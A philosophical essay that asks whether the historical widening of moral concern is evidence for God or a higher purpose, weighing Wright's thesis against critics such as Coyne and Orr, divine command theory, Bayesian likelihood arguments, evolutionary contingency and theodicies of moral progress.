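Mathematics is the usual model for truths that need no maker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill thought that moral principles could also hold without a legislator. Philosophers disagree about whether numbers exist, however, which makes mathematics a less secure model. In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), Hartry Field tried to show that physicists could in principle do without numbers by rewriting part of Newton's theory of gravity without them. Liggins considers a similar treatment of the floor tiles, in which the explanation mentions only tiles and how they can fit together. If such rewriting succeeded everywhere, mathematics would provide no example of useful truths about things beyond nature, and a moral realist who relied on the comparison would need a different one.

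### Does finding that cooperation pays show that it is right?

In his 2008 essay "The Moral Instinct", Steven Pinker suggests a natural way for people to arrive at such truths. He compares morality with arithmetic. People evolved a crude sense of number and used it to discover truths that they could not have changed. Perhaps they were also born with a crude moral sense, and reality has led them from there to some conclusions rather than others. He points to two features of the world that might do this. In many situations, two people both do better if each helps the other. And no one can expect others to take him seriously if he claims that his interests matter more just because they are his.

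The mathematics of cooperation is certainly real, but it contains no preference for fairness. Suppose that a lord and a peasant can produce goods worth 100 if they agree on how to share them. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out what two rational bargainers would agree on. In a simple case like this one, each receives what he would have had without a deal, plus half of the gain from making one. If the lord would have 50 without a deal and the peasant nothing, the gain is 50:

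Lord: 50 + 25 = 75

Peasant: 0 + 25 = 25

Now suppose the lord can threaten, at no cost to himself, to burn down the peasant's house if he refuses. The peasant would then be at −40 without a deal, so together they would have 10, and the gain from agreeing rises to 90:

Lord: 50 + 45 = 95

Peasant: −40 + 45 = 5

Both men still do better by cooperating, and by a larger margin than before. The second result follows from the same theorem as the first, but the peasant has lost four-fifths of his share to a threat. Someone who knew all the mathematics would know what each man could expect to get, but not that there was anything wrong with the second bargain, so discovering that cooperation benefits people is different from discovering that it is right.

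Pinker's second feature comes closer. The lord can't give the peasant a good reason why his comfort matters more than the peasant's, but he has soldiers, so he doesn't have to give one. It is probably true that he ought to be able to justify himself to the peasant, but that is an added moral premise.

Thomas Hobbes, writing in the seventeenth century, did without any such premise. He called his laws of nature theorems about what keeps people alive. Critics of this tradition say it explains prudence but leaves out morality. Arvan says that he and David Gauthier reply that nearly everyone accepts that people have reason to take the means to their ends, whereas many doubt that there are any further moral truths, so it may be worth revising our idea of morality to fit. Gauthier excludes bargains that begin from threats, which would protect the peasant. But he then has to show that the lord himself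 would do better without the threat, which may not be true if the lord can make threats safely.

Railton's theory does not have this problem. He counts the peasant's interests equally with the lord's, so he can condemn the second bargain even though it is advantageous. But he can't guarantee that the lord has a reason to care. Believers in objective reasons, such as Nagel, hold that the lord does have one, and this is the main attraction of a standard beyond nature. The history of morality doesn't show whether they are right, because a lord who ignored a real reason would behave just like a lord who had none.

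### Is the source of the standard good?

Robert Adams, an American philosopher who did much to revive religious theories of ethics, thinks the comparison with logic and mathematics fails to account for the guilt and blame attached to breaking an obligation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, a woman who makes a mistake in logic may feel silly, but she has no cause to feel guilty unless she was culpably careless. Someone who breaks an obligation deserves blame, and Adams thinks this is because obligations arise within relationships, such as those between parents and children or between citizens and their country. Because human societies can demand evil things, he looks for the source of moral obligation in a relationship with a good and loving God.

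Plato raised the classic difficulty for such views in his dialogue the *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro is about to prosecute his own father for leaving a labourer tied up in a ditch to die. He is sure that the prosecution is pious, and he tells Socrates that piety is what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

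If God commands kindness because it is good, then it was already good, and the standard doesn't come from God. If kindness is good only because God commands it, he could have made cruelty good by commanding that instead. William of Ockham, in the fourteenth century, seems to have accepted that theft would be right if God commanded it. On this second view, calling God good would only mean that he approves of himself, so it would be hard to see what anyone was praising him for.

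In an early version of his theory, Adams tried to avoid the second result by proposing that for an action to be wrong is for it to be contrary to the commands of a loving God (*Moral Arguments for Theistic Belief*, 1979). A being who commanded cruelty for its own sake would not be loving, so disobeying him would not be wrong. Adams thinks the theory makes moral facts objective and non-natural, but easier to understand than most non-natural facts, since people know roughly what a command is.

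Because atheists can use the word "wrong" competently, Adams doesn't claim that it means "forbidden by God". People knew that some things were hot long before they knew what heat was, and he says we can likewise know that torture is wrong without yet knowing what wrongness is. He can therefore reassure anyone who worries that cruelty would be permissible if God did not exist. If there is no God, his theory is false and the best alternative is presumably true, so cruelty is still wrong. But this reassurance weakens the argument from morality to God, because an atheist can be just as certain that cruelty is wrong. Adams can still argue that his theory best explains the wrongness, but a naturalist such as Railton can use the same comparison with heat to argue that wrongness has turned out to consist in harm to people's interests.

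Adams argues that wrongness can't just be whatever a loving God would forbid if he existed, because love alone doesn't settle everything such a God would forbid. Suppose someone could painlessly and secretly kill an unhappy man who wants to live, and other people would be happier as a result. Adams thinks one loving God might forbid this and another might not, so wrongness has to depend on the will of an actual God. This protects the argument, but it also brings back some of the arbitrariness. If a loving God could have permitted the killing, its wrongness depends on a choice he could have made differently.

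If God's commands bind us because he is loving, love seems to be good before he commands anything, which raises the question of why love matters. Adams answered this in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999) by separating goodness from obligation. In his view, obligations come from God's commands, but goodness is likeness to God's nature, which he didn't choose. A kind act is good because it resembles God, who is the standard of goodness. Since God's commands express a nature that is already good, they are not arbitrary as Socrates's question suggests.

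The philosopher William Alston defended a similar view by comparing God with the metre bar. It made no sense to ask what made the bar a metre long, because the bar was the standard for other lengths. Perhaps it makes equally little sense to ask what makes God good. But any other bar would have served as well, so the comparison raises the question of whether being like a cruel creator would have been good if one had existed instead.

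Adams can reply that a cruel creator would be too unlike anything we admire to be what the word "good" refers to. He thinks our ordinary judgements about what is excellent help to determine what "good" refers to, as ordinary experience of rivers and rain helps to determine what "water" refers to. This answer is coherent, and it avoids the objection that God could make cruelty good by ordering it. But critics can still ask whether God is the standard because he is loving and just. If so, love and justice seem to explain why he is the standard, and an atheist could take them as her standard without God. If not, it is a fortunate coincidence that the standard of goodness has the qualities people already thought were good.

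Even if Adams is right, his God need not influence history. Adams notes that his argument from the nature of right and wrong implies little about God's power and doesn't obviously rule out a "senate of deities" who always agree. A being could set the standard of goodness without doing anything to bring people closer to it. To explain a historical trend toward moral progress, a believer would need a further claim about what God does or how he set up the world.

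Wright looks at history first and asks what kind of purpose it suggests. When he said that a world with more suffering than happiness might point to an evil purpose, he was judging the purpose by a standard he already had. That is in effect the first answer to Socrates's question, that goodness doesn't depend on the source. Such a purpose might help to explain why people have become better, but it could not be what makes the change an improvement.

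## If natural causes explain the trend, what is left for a purpose to explain?

Wright explains moral progress without mentioning a purpose. In his account, new technology gives people more to gain from strangers, self-interest leads them to tolerate those strangers, and an evolved capacity for sympathy makes this easier. If that is enough to explain the trend, adding a purpose seems to explain nothing more.

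Coyne puts this objection in terms of parsimony, the principle that an explanation should assume no more than it needs. In The New Republic, he offers two simpler accounts of moral progress. One is Peter Singer's, in which reasoning widens people's concern. The other is from the Finnish philosopher Edvard Westermarck, who thought altruism began in small communities and expanded naturally. Coyne allows that both may be wrong, but says they assume only population growth, altruism and rationality, whereas Wright adds a deity. On his blog, Why Evolution Is True, he asks why anyone would put "an unnecessary layer of divinity" on top of a process that works without it.

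The comparison isn't quite fair. Singer's and Westermarck's theories compete with Wright's account of history, which also relies on natural causes. The purpose is a separate addition, and a believer could add it to Singer's theory too, by asking why the world contains creatures who can reason. But Coyne is right that the addition has a drawback, since natural causes with a purpose behind them can't be more probable than the natural causes alone. Parsimony is a good reason to start with a low probability for a purpose, but it doesn't settle whether evidence could raise it.

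The evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr argues in The New York Review of Books that if Wright's materialist account of moral progress succeeds, it is evidence "neither for nor against anything transcendent". Similarly, economists explain the long growth of trade and wealth by mutual gain, and nobody infers from it that someone is guiding the market. Orr thinks the failure of Wright's account would be equally uninformative, because either God or some other natural cause might then be driving moral progress.

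The science journalist Nicholas Wade says, in a passage on the Discover blog Gene Expression, that Wright leaves it "fuzzy" whether he thinks a deity exists. In *Michael Shermer and Robert Wright on evolution and "purpose"* (Why Evolution Is True, 2017), Coyne similarly complains that Wright never says what the "meta-natural selection" behind evolution might be. This vagueness makes Orr's objection harder to answer, because nobody can say how probable moral progress would be under a purpose with no stated aim.

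Wright partly agrees with such critics. He says that nobody needs a mystical force to explain the trend. In Metanexus, he claims only that the trend is "closer to being evidence of divinity than its opposite would be". This means that the trend is more likely if history has a purpose than if it does not, so the likelihood ratio is above one. But it could be only slightly above one, and Wright still has to explain why a purpose would make the trend more likely.

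### When a full explanation is still evidence

If a lawn is wet at six every morning, a valve and a timer can completely explain why. The timer is still evidence that somebody wanted the lawn watered, because timers are rarely found where nobody wants anything watered. A river that floods a meadow every spring also completely explains why the grass is wet, but it is not evidence that anyone wanted it wet. Orr's conclusion is correct if Wright's mechanism is like the river, but not if it is like the timer.

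Let M be the natural mechanism, E the moral trend and S a purposeful source. Wright's source never intervenes, so it can affect the trend only by affecting whether the mechanism exists. Let *a* be the probability of the trend if the mechanism exists, and *b* its probability if the mechanism does not, in both cases with or without a source. Then:

P(E given S) = *a* × P(M given S) + *b* × (1 − P(M given S))

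The same formula holds without a source. Subtracting one from the other gives:

P(E given S) − P(E given no S) = (*a* − *b*) × (P(M given S) − P(M given no S))

The trend therefore supports a purposeful source only if it supports the mechanism and the mechanism is more likely with such a source than without one. In the following example, *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.1.

| | M with a source | M without a source | E with a source | E without a source | Likelihood ratio |
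|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Like the timer** | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.67 |
| **Like the river** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |

A person who gave a source a 10 percent chance would raise that estimate to about 16 percent in the first case and leave it at 10 percent in the second, even though the mechanism explains the trend equally well in both.

The trend also can't be better evidence for a source than the mechanism is. In the first row, the mechanism is twice as probable with a source as without one, so the ratio for the trend can't exceed two. If historians had established the mechanism by studying trade routes and treaties, she would already have counted that factor of two, and learning about the trend would give her no further evidence for a source.

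Orr's second claim, that the failure of Wright's account would also be uninformative, doesn't hold in the first case. The probability that there is no such mechanism is 0.2 with a source and 0.6 without one, so its absence would count three to one against a source. Anyone who treats the mechanism as evidence for a purpose has to accept that its absence would be evidence against one.

Orr does think the mechanism is incomplete. He asks what material benefit people gained by extending moral concern to Black slaves, and says that most abolitionists acted because they thought Christian doctrine required it, whether or not they had anything to gain. He also notes that Wright, after arguing for hundreds of pages that mutual gain makes religion more tolerant, says near the end of *The Evolution of God* that religion must now help people imagine one another's lives because mutual gain isn't enough.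 The American Prospect similarly points out that no historian would explain the Reformation by papal corruption and the seizure of monastic wealth without also discussing what Luther and Calvin believed.

If the mechanism is weaker than Wright thinks, the trend is also weaker evidence for a source. Lowering *a* from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces the ratio in the first case from 1.67 to 1.44. Other natural causes may explain what self-interest does not, so a gap in Wright's explanation is not necessarily evidence of divine help. The abolitionists' convictions, for example, were natural causes, whatever made those convictions true or false.

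### Why is there a world in which cooperation pays?

Defenders of a purpose can accept the natural explanation and still ask why the mechanism exists. Wright says in Metanexus that natural selection is such a powerful creative engine that we may wonder whether it was itself designed. He proposed a bargain in a 2009 newspaper article that Coyne discusses. Believers would accept that God's creative role ended when he "unleashed the algorithm of natural selection", and atheists would grant that the algorithm's power adds "at least an iota of plausibility" to such a God.

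Coyne refused, saying that natural selection is simply what happens when self-copying things compete. Nobody has to arrange this, just as nobody had to arrange the rule for when peace between two trading cities is stable. That rule would hold in any possible world, so its probability is 1 with or without a source, and it can't be evidence for one. A creator could have made a world without cities, but couldn't have changed which payoffs make peace between them stable.

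Wright suggests that if evolution keeps arriving at the same moral intuitions, natural selection may have "discovered" moral rules that already existed. Coyne answers that evolution also arrives at infanticide. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs, which makes the mothers fertile again sooner. Male langur monkeys do the same. The advantage of killing another male's young under those conditions is as timeless as the advantage of returning favours, but nobody thinks that lions discovered a moral rule.

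A purposeful source could affect only things that could have been different. The world might have contained no self-copying molecules. Its cleverest animals might all have lived like octopuses, most of which are solitary and die within a few years. The mathematics of repeated cooperation would still have been true, but few animals would have met the same partner often enough for it to matter. Even among sociable toolmakers, the available materials might have made walls and ships hard to build and explosives easy to make, so that attacking always brought greater gains than trading.

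Some believers think a self-running process would be better evidence of God than direct intervention. First Things' *Did God Really Evolve?* reports a comparison by Ard Louis, an Oxford physicist who studies how proteins fold. A Lego spaceship is impressive, he says, but Lego bricks that assembled themselves into one would be more impressive. That is true only because we know ordinary Lego bricks don't assemble themselves. We have no other universes to compare with ours, so we can't judge in the same way whether its self-running processes are exceptional.

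### What would we need to know about other worlds?

Fine-tuning arguments for God face the same difficulty. They start from the observation that life seems to depend on certain physical quantities being within narrow ranges. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg calculated that if empty space had contained more than a few hundred times as much energy as matter now does, the universe would have expanded too fast for galaxies to form. Defenders argue that a universe suitable for life is very unlikely by chance but much more likely if a creator wanted life. Weinberg did not draw that conclusion, and Wright opens *Nonzero* with Weinberg's remark that the more comprehensible the universe seems, "the more it also seems pointless".

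Weinberg could do this calculation because physicists have equations that describe what would happen if the quantity were different, but they don't know which values were possible or how likely each was. In 2001 the philosophers Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup pointed out that this is a serious problem for the argument. If the quantity could have had any value at all, with no range favoured over another of the same width, then every finite range has a probability of zero, and a range a billion times wider would look just as finely tuned.

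Someone making an argument from the moral set-up would need all this, and would also have to work out which possible worlds contain intelligent social creatures and in what share of those worlds self-interest leads them toward wider concern. No equations exist for that. They would also have to say which kind of world a purposeful source would choose, and Wright leaves that source's aims open.

The moral version does avoid one common objection to the fine-tuning argument, that we should not be surprised to find a universe suitable for life because we could not have found ourselves in any other kind. Intelligent creatures could live in a world where people always gained more by raiding than by trading, so the need for observers doesn't explain why we don't live in one.

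Wright can't easily exploit this advantage, because he also argues that moral widening was close to inevitable. Suppose we leave the existence of intelligent social creatures to the fine-tuning argument and ask what the moral direction adds. If such creatures had a 90 percent chance of developing wider concern without a purpose, the ratio could be at most:

1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11

If their chance was only 10 percent, the ratio could be as high as 10. The stronger Wright's case that the direction was inevitable for creatures like us, the less that direction can add to the evidence for a purpose. He could reply that it is inevitable only in worlds with payoffs like ours, and that such worlds are rare. But his reasons, that cooperation benefits those who take part and that technology extends its reach, seem to apply to intelligent toolmakers almost anywhere.

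### If Constantine had lost

The American Prospect observes that Wright and Coyne are divided by Wright's belief that evolution, first biological and then cultural, has an inbuilt direction, and not only by talk of God. A trend shows such a direction only if it would probably have happened even if particular events had gone differently. Wright himself raises the hardest case, that of Constantine, who converted to Christianity after winning a battle in 312 CE and whose support helped to spread it across the Roman Empire. Wright asks how powerful the force behind Paul's teaching of brotherly love across nations could be if the teaching survived only because of "a single military victory".

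He answers that the empire had made friendship between peoples more valuable, so another movement would probably have supplied it. The Marcionites, a Christian sect that rejected the Old Testament and kept Paul's letters, might have taken over. Even if Jesus had never been born, "some other vehicle" might well have carried the message. Coyne says in The New Republic that this makes the thesis impossible to refute, because one can always invent a reason why things had to happen that way.

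Wright's idea is at least coherent. If twenty movements each had an independent 10 percent chance of carrying an ethic of this kind across the empire, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

Each movement could therefore be fragile and the outcome still likely. Some evidence also suggests that Rome didn't need Christianity to take a broader view of its peoples. Stoic philosophers taught that all human beings belong to one community, and in 212 the pagan emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to almost every free inhabitant of the empire. A historian of the time said that Caracalla did it to collect more tax, which would be consistent with Wright's theory.

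But religious tolerance in the same empire also depended heavily on who was in charge. Constantine and his co-emperor agreed in 313 to let everyone worship as they chose. By the 390s, the emperor Theodosius had banned pagan worship. Rome's provinces still had as much to gain from one another, so the value of cooperation can't by itself explain the change.

Nobody can rerun the battle, but a general claim about empires can be checked against other empires. In a reply that Coyne reproduces on Why Evolution Is True, Wright points out that thinkers from the Pacific to the Mediterranean, including the Buddha, Confucius and Mozi, argued for wider moral concern in the first millennium BCE. Coyne objects that a few generous statements from each tradition don't show that it became more tolerant over time. He is right, but the statements do show that the ideas were available in several places, which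 is the part of Wright's argument that the Constantine example depends on.

Coyne's charge is stronger where Wright changes what counts as a test. According to Coyne, critics of *Nonzero* complained that when technological progress stalled in China and the Ottoman Empire, Wright called it a "caprice of history" and said the relevant unit was the whole of Eurasia. Using Eurasia as the unit may be reasonable, but it leaves the theory with only one case to explain, and Wright needed to choose it before looking at the results.

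### Replaying evolution

Wright disagrees with the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould in the same way about the history of life. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined replaying evolution from an early point and thought nothing like human intelligence would appear again. In a New Yorker essay, Wright (1999) quotes Gould's description of humanity as "a momentary cosmic accident".

Gould later compared the growth of complexity to a drunkard walking beside a wall. The drunkard is as likely to step toward the wall as away from it, but he can't pass through it, so he ends up further away. If the wall always bounces him back, his average distance after *n* steps is about:

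√(2*n* ÷ π)

That is about 8 steps after 100 steps, and about 80 after 10,000. The wall represents the simplest possible organism. Some species will become very complex even if evolution does not favour complexity.

Wright replies that living things adapt to one another as well as to the weather. The bombardier beetle evolved a scalding chemical spray that drives off predators. Skunks and a species of mouse then evolved ways to make the beetle spray harmlessly before they eat it. He also cites Harry Jerison's measurements of fossil mammals. In North America, brains grew larger relative to bodies in both predators and prey over tens of millions of years, but they hardly grew in comparable South American plant-eaters. Wright overstates his case when he says these South American animals faced no predators. South America had huge flightless hunting birds and sabre-toothed relatives of the marsupials,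 which weakens his comparison.

To tell a drunkard's walk from a real tendency, biologists can look at lineages that start far from the wall and count how many move toward it and how many move away. In the 1990s the biologist Daniel McShea did this for the complexity of mammals' backbones and found no tendency for it to increase. Jerison's findings about brains and McShea's about backbones could both be right, since evolution may favour one kind of complexity and not another.

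Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who had studied the same fossils Gould wrote about, reached the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected hundreds of cases of evolutionary convergence, in which unrelated lineages evolve similar features. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina. He concluded that something like human beings was almost bound to evolve once life had a suitable planet, though he thought such planets might be extremely rare.

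Wright makes a similar distinction between a particular player winning and anyone winning. He says *Homo sapiens* needed great luck to reach high intelligence first, but a bingo game always produces a winner. In many lottery draws, though, nobody wins the jackpot. To know whether evolution is more like bingo or a lottery, we would need to know how likely each species was to reach high intelligence.

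He argues that the ingredients of human intelligence, including tool use, simple language, the exchange of favours and competition between coalitions, are scattered across the animal kingdom. Coyne answers that flying fish don't show that fully flying fish were inevitable. A rough calculation shows why they can't settle it. Suppose that four billion species have lived on Earth, and that four necessary traits each reach a high level in one species in a hundred, independently of the others. The expected number of species with all four is:

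4,000,000,000 × (1/100)^4 = 40

If each trait reaches that level in one species in a thousand, the expected number falls to 0.004. The traits are not independent, because closely related species share them and one trait can encourage another. But nobody knows the real figures, and a tenfold difference in them is enough to change the answer from almost certain to almost impossible.

Biologists can replay evolution on a small scale. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* and froze samples as they evolved. All twelve came to grow faster and to have larger cells. After more than 30,000 generations, one population began to feed on citrate when oxygen was present, which this species normally can't do. Zachary Blount restarted that population from the frozen samples, and the ability reappeared only in bacteria from later generations, which had already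 acquired a change that made it possible.

Gould could cite the citrate-eating bacteria as evidence of contingency, and Conway Morris could cite the larger cells as evidence of inevitability. But in 2016 another laboratory produced citrate-eaters within about a hundred generations by growing the bacteria where citrate was much more important as food. So even a result that seems freakish can become likely when conditions strongly favour it. The experiments don't show how strongly conditions on Earth favoured a moral species, but they suggest that calling an outcome "inevitable" means little without specifying the starting point and the conditions.

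### Replaying human history

In a few cases, societies developed separately, which lets us check whether the same trends recur. People reached the Americas more than 15,000 years ago and had almost no contact with the rest of the world until 1492, yet both hemispheres developed farming, cities, writing and empires. This is good evidence for Wright's claim that societies tend to become more complex, but much weaker evidence that they tend to become kinder. The Aztecs had large markets and long-distance merchants, but they also sacrificed captives from neighbouring peoples.

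In 2016 Joseph Watts and colleagues compared 93 traditional societies descended from seafarers who settled islands across the Pacific and Indian Oceans. Human sacrifice occurred in 5 of the 20 most equal societies, 17 of the 46 moderately stratified ones and 18 of the 27 most stratified. Their analysis, which allowed for shared ancestry, suggested that sacrifice helped elites keep their power. These societies evidently did not become gentler as they became more hierarchical.

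Wright could answer that larger societies outgrow cruelty of this kind. Rome, for example, banned human sacrifice in 97 BCE. But he would have to say beforehand how large or interdependent a society must be before its concern for others should widen. If societies beyond that point became less tolerant of outsiders about as often as they became more tolerant, the direction would not be built in. His mechanism would also not be responsible for the trend if tolerance rose and fell independently of how much people had to gain from one another. Such results would be evidence about a purpose only if a purpose had made the mechanism more likely.

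Wright expects people who fail to widen their compassion to face chaos and collapse, so the clearest counterexample would be a stable, prosperous world empire that remained cruel. History contains only smaller examples, such as Sparta, which lived for some three centuries on the labour of the helots, a subject population it terrorised and could kill without penalty. Most helots became free around 369 BCE, after a Theban army invaded.

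## Does this history fit belief in God better than unguided nature?

Theism is easier to compare with the historical record than Wright's higher purpose, which has no stated aim. Theism here means belief in an all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect creator. Such a creator would care how people treat one another and could influence it. We can therefore ask what moral history he would be likely to bring about or allow, and whether the actual history looks more like that or more like what we would expect from unguided nature.

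### Why a good God might want a world that improves

The philosopher Richard Swinburne thinks God would have a strong reason to create beings who are aware of right and wrong. He argues that only such beings can freely choose good over evil (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Creatures who can learn about morality, argue about it and teach their children will probably improve over time, so a theist can say she would expect moral progress.

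But people can improve only if they start out ignorant or wicked, and it isn't obvious why a perfect being would create them that way instead of making people who treated one another well from the beginning. A theist who expects moral progress therefore needs a theodicy, an account of why a good God would permit evil.

John Hick, another British philosopher, offered one of the best-known theodicies. As Hemmingsen (2019) describes it in *Soul-making and social progress*, God creates people in two stages. God first makes people who are intelligent and sociable but morally immature, who then grow through their own choices. Hick thinks virtue that a person earns by resisting temptation is worth more than virtue she was created with. Nobody can earn courage without danger or patience without frustration, so God has to allow some evil. Hick admits that he can't prove earned virtue is worth more,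 and can only hope that others find the idea as convincing as he does.

Hick's view explains why individuals might need to grow, but Hemmingsen points out that individual growth differs from social progress. A woman in a peaceful modern country can develop patience and courage by nursing a dying parent, without living in a society with slavery. If people can develop as much virtue in a just society as in a cruel one, God could have started humanity in a just society, with much less suffering. If they can't, Hick should regret the abolition of slavery, because it removed an opportunity for moral growth.

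Hick could say that a better society gives its children a head start. Hemmingsen imagines a scale on which moral perfection is 100 and children in a more advanced society begin at 10 or 20 instead of 0. If the head start makes their eventual virtue less valuable, Hick should oppose it. Otherwise, he has to explain why God didn't start everyone at 99.

Eslami and Egonsson (2021), in *Progress on the Problem of Evil*, propose the Moral Progress Approach, which avoids part of this difficulty. They argue that progress is itself valuable, so an imperfect world that improves may be preferable to one that was perfect from the start. Not even an all-powerful God could make a perfect world get better. They distinguish their view from Hick's soul-making, which values the virtuous characters that people earn through struggle. Eslami and Egonsson value improvement itself, provided that it leads to a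 good result. On their view, if God had started humanity in a just society, the world would have lacked something valuable even if everyone in it had become just as virtuous.

Metcalf (2019), in *An Axiological-Trajectory Theodicy*, argues that a world is better, other things being equal, if the amount of pointless evil in it falls over time. He asks readers to imagine having to create one of three worlds, knowing only that evil increases in the first, stays level in the second and decreases in the third. He would choose the third, and he notes how much people enjoy stories in which someone rises from misery to happiness. He concludes that theism predicts a world that improves, while atheism makes no particular prediction, so improvement may be evidence for God.

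The choice between three worlds doesn't isolate the value of improvement, because most people will assume that the improving world ends up better than the others. A fairer test compares a world where a million people suffer terribly before conditions improve with one where nobody ever does. Readers enjoy stories about overcoming misery partly because nobody really suffers in them, but anyone who chose the first world for its improvement would be asking a great deal of the million people who suffered.

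Metcalf measures a world's improvement from its worst point to its last change, and he accepts the strange consequence that any extra evil at the worst point makes the improvement larger. If one fewer fawn had burned to death in a forest fire, he says, the world's trajectory would have been very slightly less positive. The same would be true if one more captive had escaped from a slave ship when the trade was at its height. He doesn't claim that improvement always outweighs suffering, and he allows that some worlds would begin too badly for God to create. But he gives no way to tell whether ours is one of them.

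He also considers the objection that God would be using the victims as a means to an end. He answers that God foresees their suffering without intending it, and may compensate them with eternal happiness. The first answer is doubtful, because on this theory the improvement consists in reducing evil, which requires some evil to exist first. The second may comfort the victims, but it doesn't explain why God allowed them to suffer.

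The theory also depends on the total amount of evil in the world, which may not be falling. Metcalf cites the smaller share of the world's population killed in recent wars, but his theory concerns the total, and the growth of industrial farming may have raised it.

Some Christians never expected moral progress. *Eschatological Problems III*, an essay on the website of the American theologian John Walvoord, describes believers who are sure that God will triumph in the end but doubt that history or revelation supports a theory of moral progress. They expect good and evil to develop side by side. If people who believe in the same God disagree about whether he would make history improve, it is harder to claim that his existence clearly predicts improvement.

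### Why did it take so long?

Jeffery Jay Lowder, a co-founder of the website Internet Infidels, thinks a good God would have taught people right from wrong sooner. In Secular Frontier's *If Theism is True, Why Is There Moral Progress*, he asks why nobody 2,000 years ago clearly declared that slavery and misogyny were wrong, and why God let so many people hold mistaken moral beliefs for so long. He compares this to letting small children think it is fine to hit people and leaving them to discover the truth as teenagers, which no good parent would do.

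A theist can answer that some moral prophets did appear early. Philo of Alexandria, writing about 2,000 years ago, reported that the Essenes, a Jewish sect, kept no slaves and denounced slave owners as unjust. Gregory of Nyssa attacked slavery in a sermon on the book of Ecclesiastes in about 380. Hart (2001), in *The ‘Whole Humanity’*, says no other surviving ancient text, whether Christian, Jewish or pagan, condemns slavery so fiercely.

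Huffmaster (2019) doubts that Gregory was an abolitionist. He reads the sermon as a theological argument that uses slavery mainly as a contrast to help explain God's authority. He may be right about Gregory's aim, but a slave owner in the congregation would still have heard that he had no right to own people. Huffmaster also points out that opinion inside and outside the church overwhelmingly accepted slavery, which is more damaging to the theist's reply. According to an essay on OUPblog, many Christian thinkers considered slavery a sad but inevitable result of the first human sin, or even an expression of God's will.

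These examples therefore answer Lowder's question as he worded it, but they raise another. If God inspired Gregory, why did more than fourteen centuries pass before Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most British colonies? A naturalist would also expect a few people in any large society to question its customs and most of their neighbours to ignore them. Scattered early insights are possible on either view, so they are weak evidence for theism.

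Many Christians reply that God taught people gradually. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus says that Moses allowed divorce because people's hearts were hard. Perhaps God tolerated slavery for the same reason, and limited it at a time when people would have ignored a ban. But the laws attributed to Moses required farmers to leave their fields unplanted every seventh year, a heavy demand on people with little food to spare. The Book of Leviticus forbids pork but lets Israelites buy slaves from the surrounding nations. A theist who doesn't think God wrote these laws can dismiss the example, but then needs other evidence that God taught people gradually.

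The bigger problem is that other people suffer for the learner's mistakes. A pupil who gets a sum wrong has to redo it herself, whereas when a slaveholder misunderstood morality, someone else was whipped. Parents do teach children gradually, but they stop a toddler from hitting his sister long before he can understand why he shouldn't.

Another reply is that God can't make people good without taking away their freedom. Hick rejects a simple version of this, since he thinks a perfectly good being could be free to sin and never do so. But he thinks people directly aware of God's infinite power and goodness would be too overwhelmed to love him freely, so God keeps what Hick calls an "epistemic distance" from them. This might explain why God's existence isn't obvious, but a person can know that slavery is wrong without knowing that God exists.

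Moral knowledge doesn't force anyone to act on it. Patrick Henry knew he could not justify owning slaves, but he kept owning them. On Swinburne's account, people need to know right from wrong to choose freely between them, so ignorance would limit the freedom that God is supposed to value. Slavery also took away the freedom of millions of people who had made no choice.

A better reply is that God may have wanted people to have the responsibility of working out morality together, as they worked out medicine, since a shared discovery can be worth more to people than an answer they are given. This is a good reason for God to leave some moral questions open, but a much weaker reason to leave open whether one person may own another, especially for thousands of years.

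### Does moral progress make God less believable?

The Canadian philosopher J. L. Schellenberg accepts that people have become better at understanding goodness, and he sees in this "a new way of providing convincing support for atheism". In Reading Religion's *Progressive Atheism*, a review of his 2019 book of that name, the philosopher Eric Steinhart summarises the argument roughly as follows:

1. People understand what makes a person good much better than their ancestors did.
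2. God, if he exists, is a perfectly good person.
3. People today therefore understand better what God would be like.
4. On this better understanding, God is even less likely to have made a world like ours.

A person who thought an ideal father was stern and distant might not be surprised if God ignored his children's cries, but someone who thinks a good father is close to his children and feels their pain would be more surprised. Schellenberg applies this reasoning to the horrors people suffer, the violence in the world, and the fact that God's existence is not clearer to people.

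Metcalf, who had used moral progress to defend theism, later used it to strengthen the case against God. In *Underestimating the Problem of Evil*, Metcalf (2022) observes that past moral mistakes have mostly been in the same direction. People underestimated what they owed strangers, cared about too few kinds of creature, treated irrelevant differences such as skin colour as important, and gave rulers too much authority. If philosophers still make such mistakes, Metcalf argues, they probably underestimate how strong God's reasons to prevent suffering would be.

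Metcalf's most original point is about authority. Some theists, including Swinburne, argue that God may allow people to suffer for a good purpose because he has something like a parent's authority over them. But people have repeatedly overestimated what authority permits. They once thought kings could do almost anything to their subjects, and allowed parents far more power over children than most would now accept. Metcalf thinks we should expect to have made the same mistake about God.

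A theist can reply that compassion doesn't rule out permitting pain. A doctor with no anaesthetic may set a child's broken leg, and caring more about the child may make her hold the leg more firmly. Schellenberg would have to show that an all-powerful God is never in a comparable position, which moral progress alone doesn't establish.

The theist can also use the history against Schellenberg. If people have been so wrong about morality, they may still be wrong about what God would permit. But by Metcalf's account our moral mistakes have been one-sided, so we can probably tell in which direction we are still wrong, just as a clock that has run slow at every check is probably slow now. And if the theist says that nobody can judge what God would permit, she can't also say that God would probably want moral progress, so she would have to give up progress as evidence for God.

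These arguments apply only to a God who is perfectly good and able to prevent evil. Reading Religion suggests that the same progress could support process theology, in which God is not complete from the beginning and develops along with the universe. Such a God might have been doing all he could in every century.

### Putting both halves of the evidence together

A theist may point to moral progress, and a naturalist may answer that it came late and unevenly, after millions of victims had lost their freedom or their lives. A fair comparison of the two views has to include both parts of this history.

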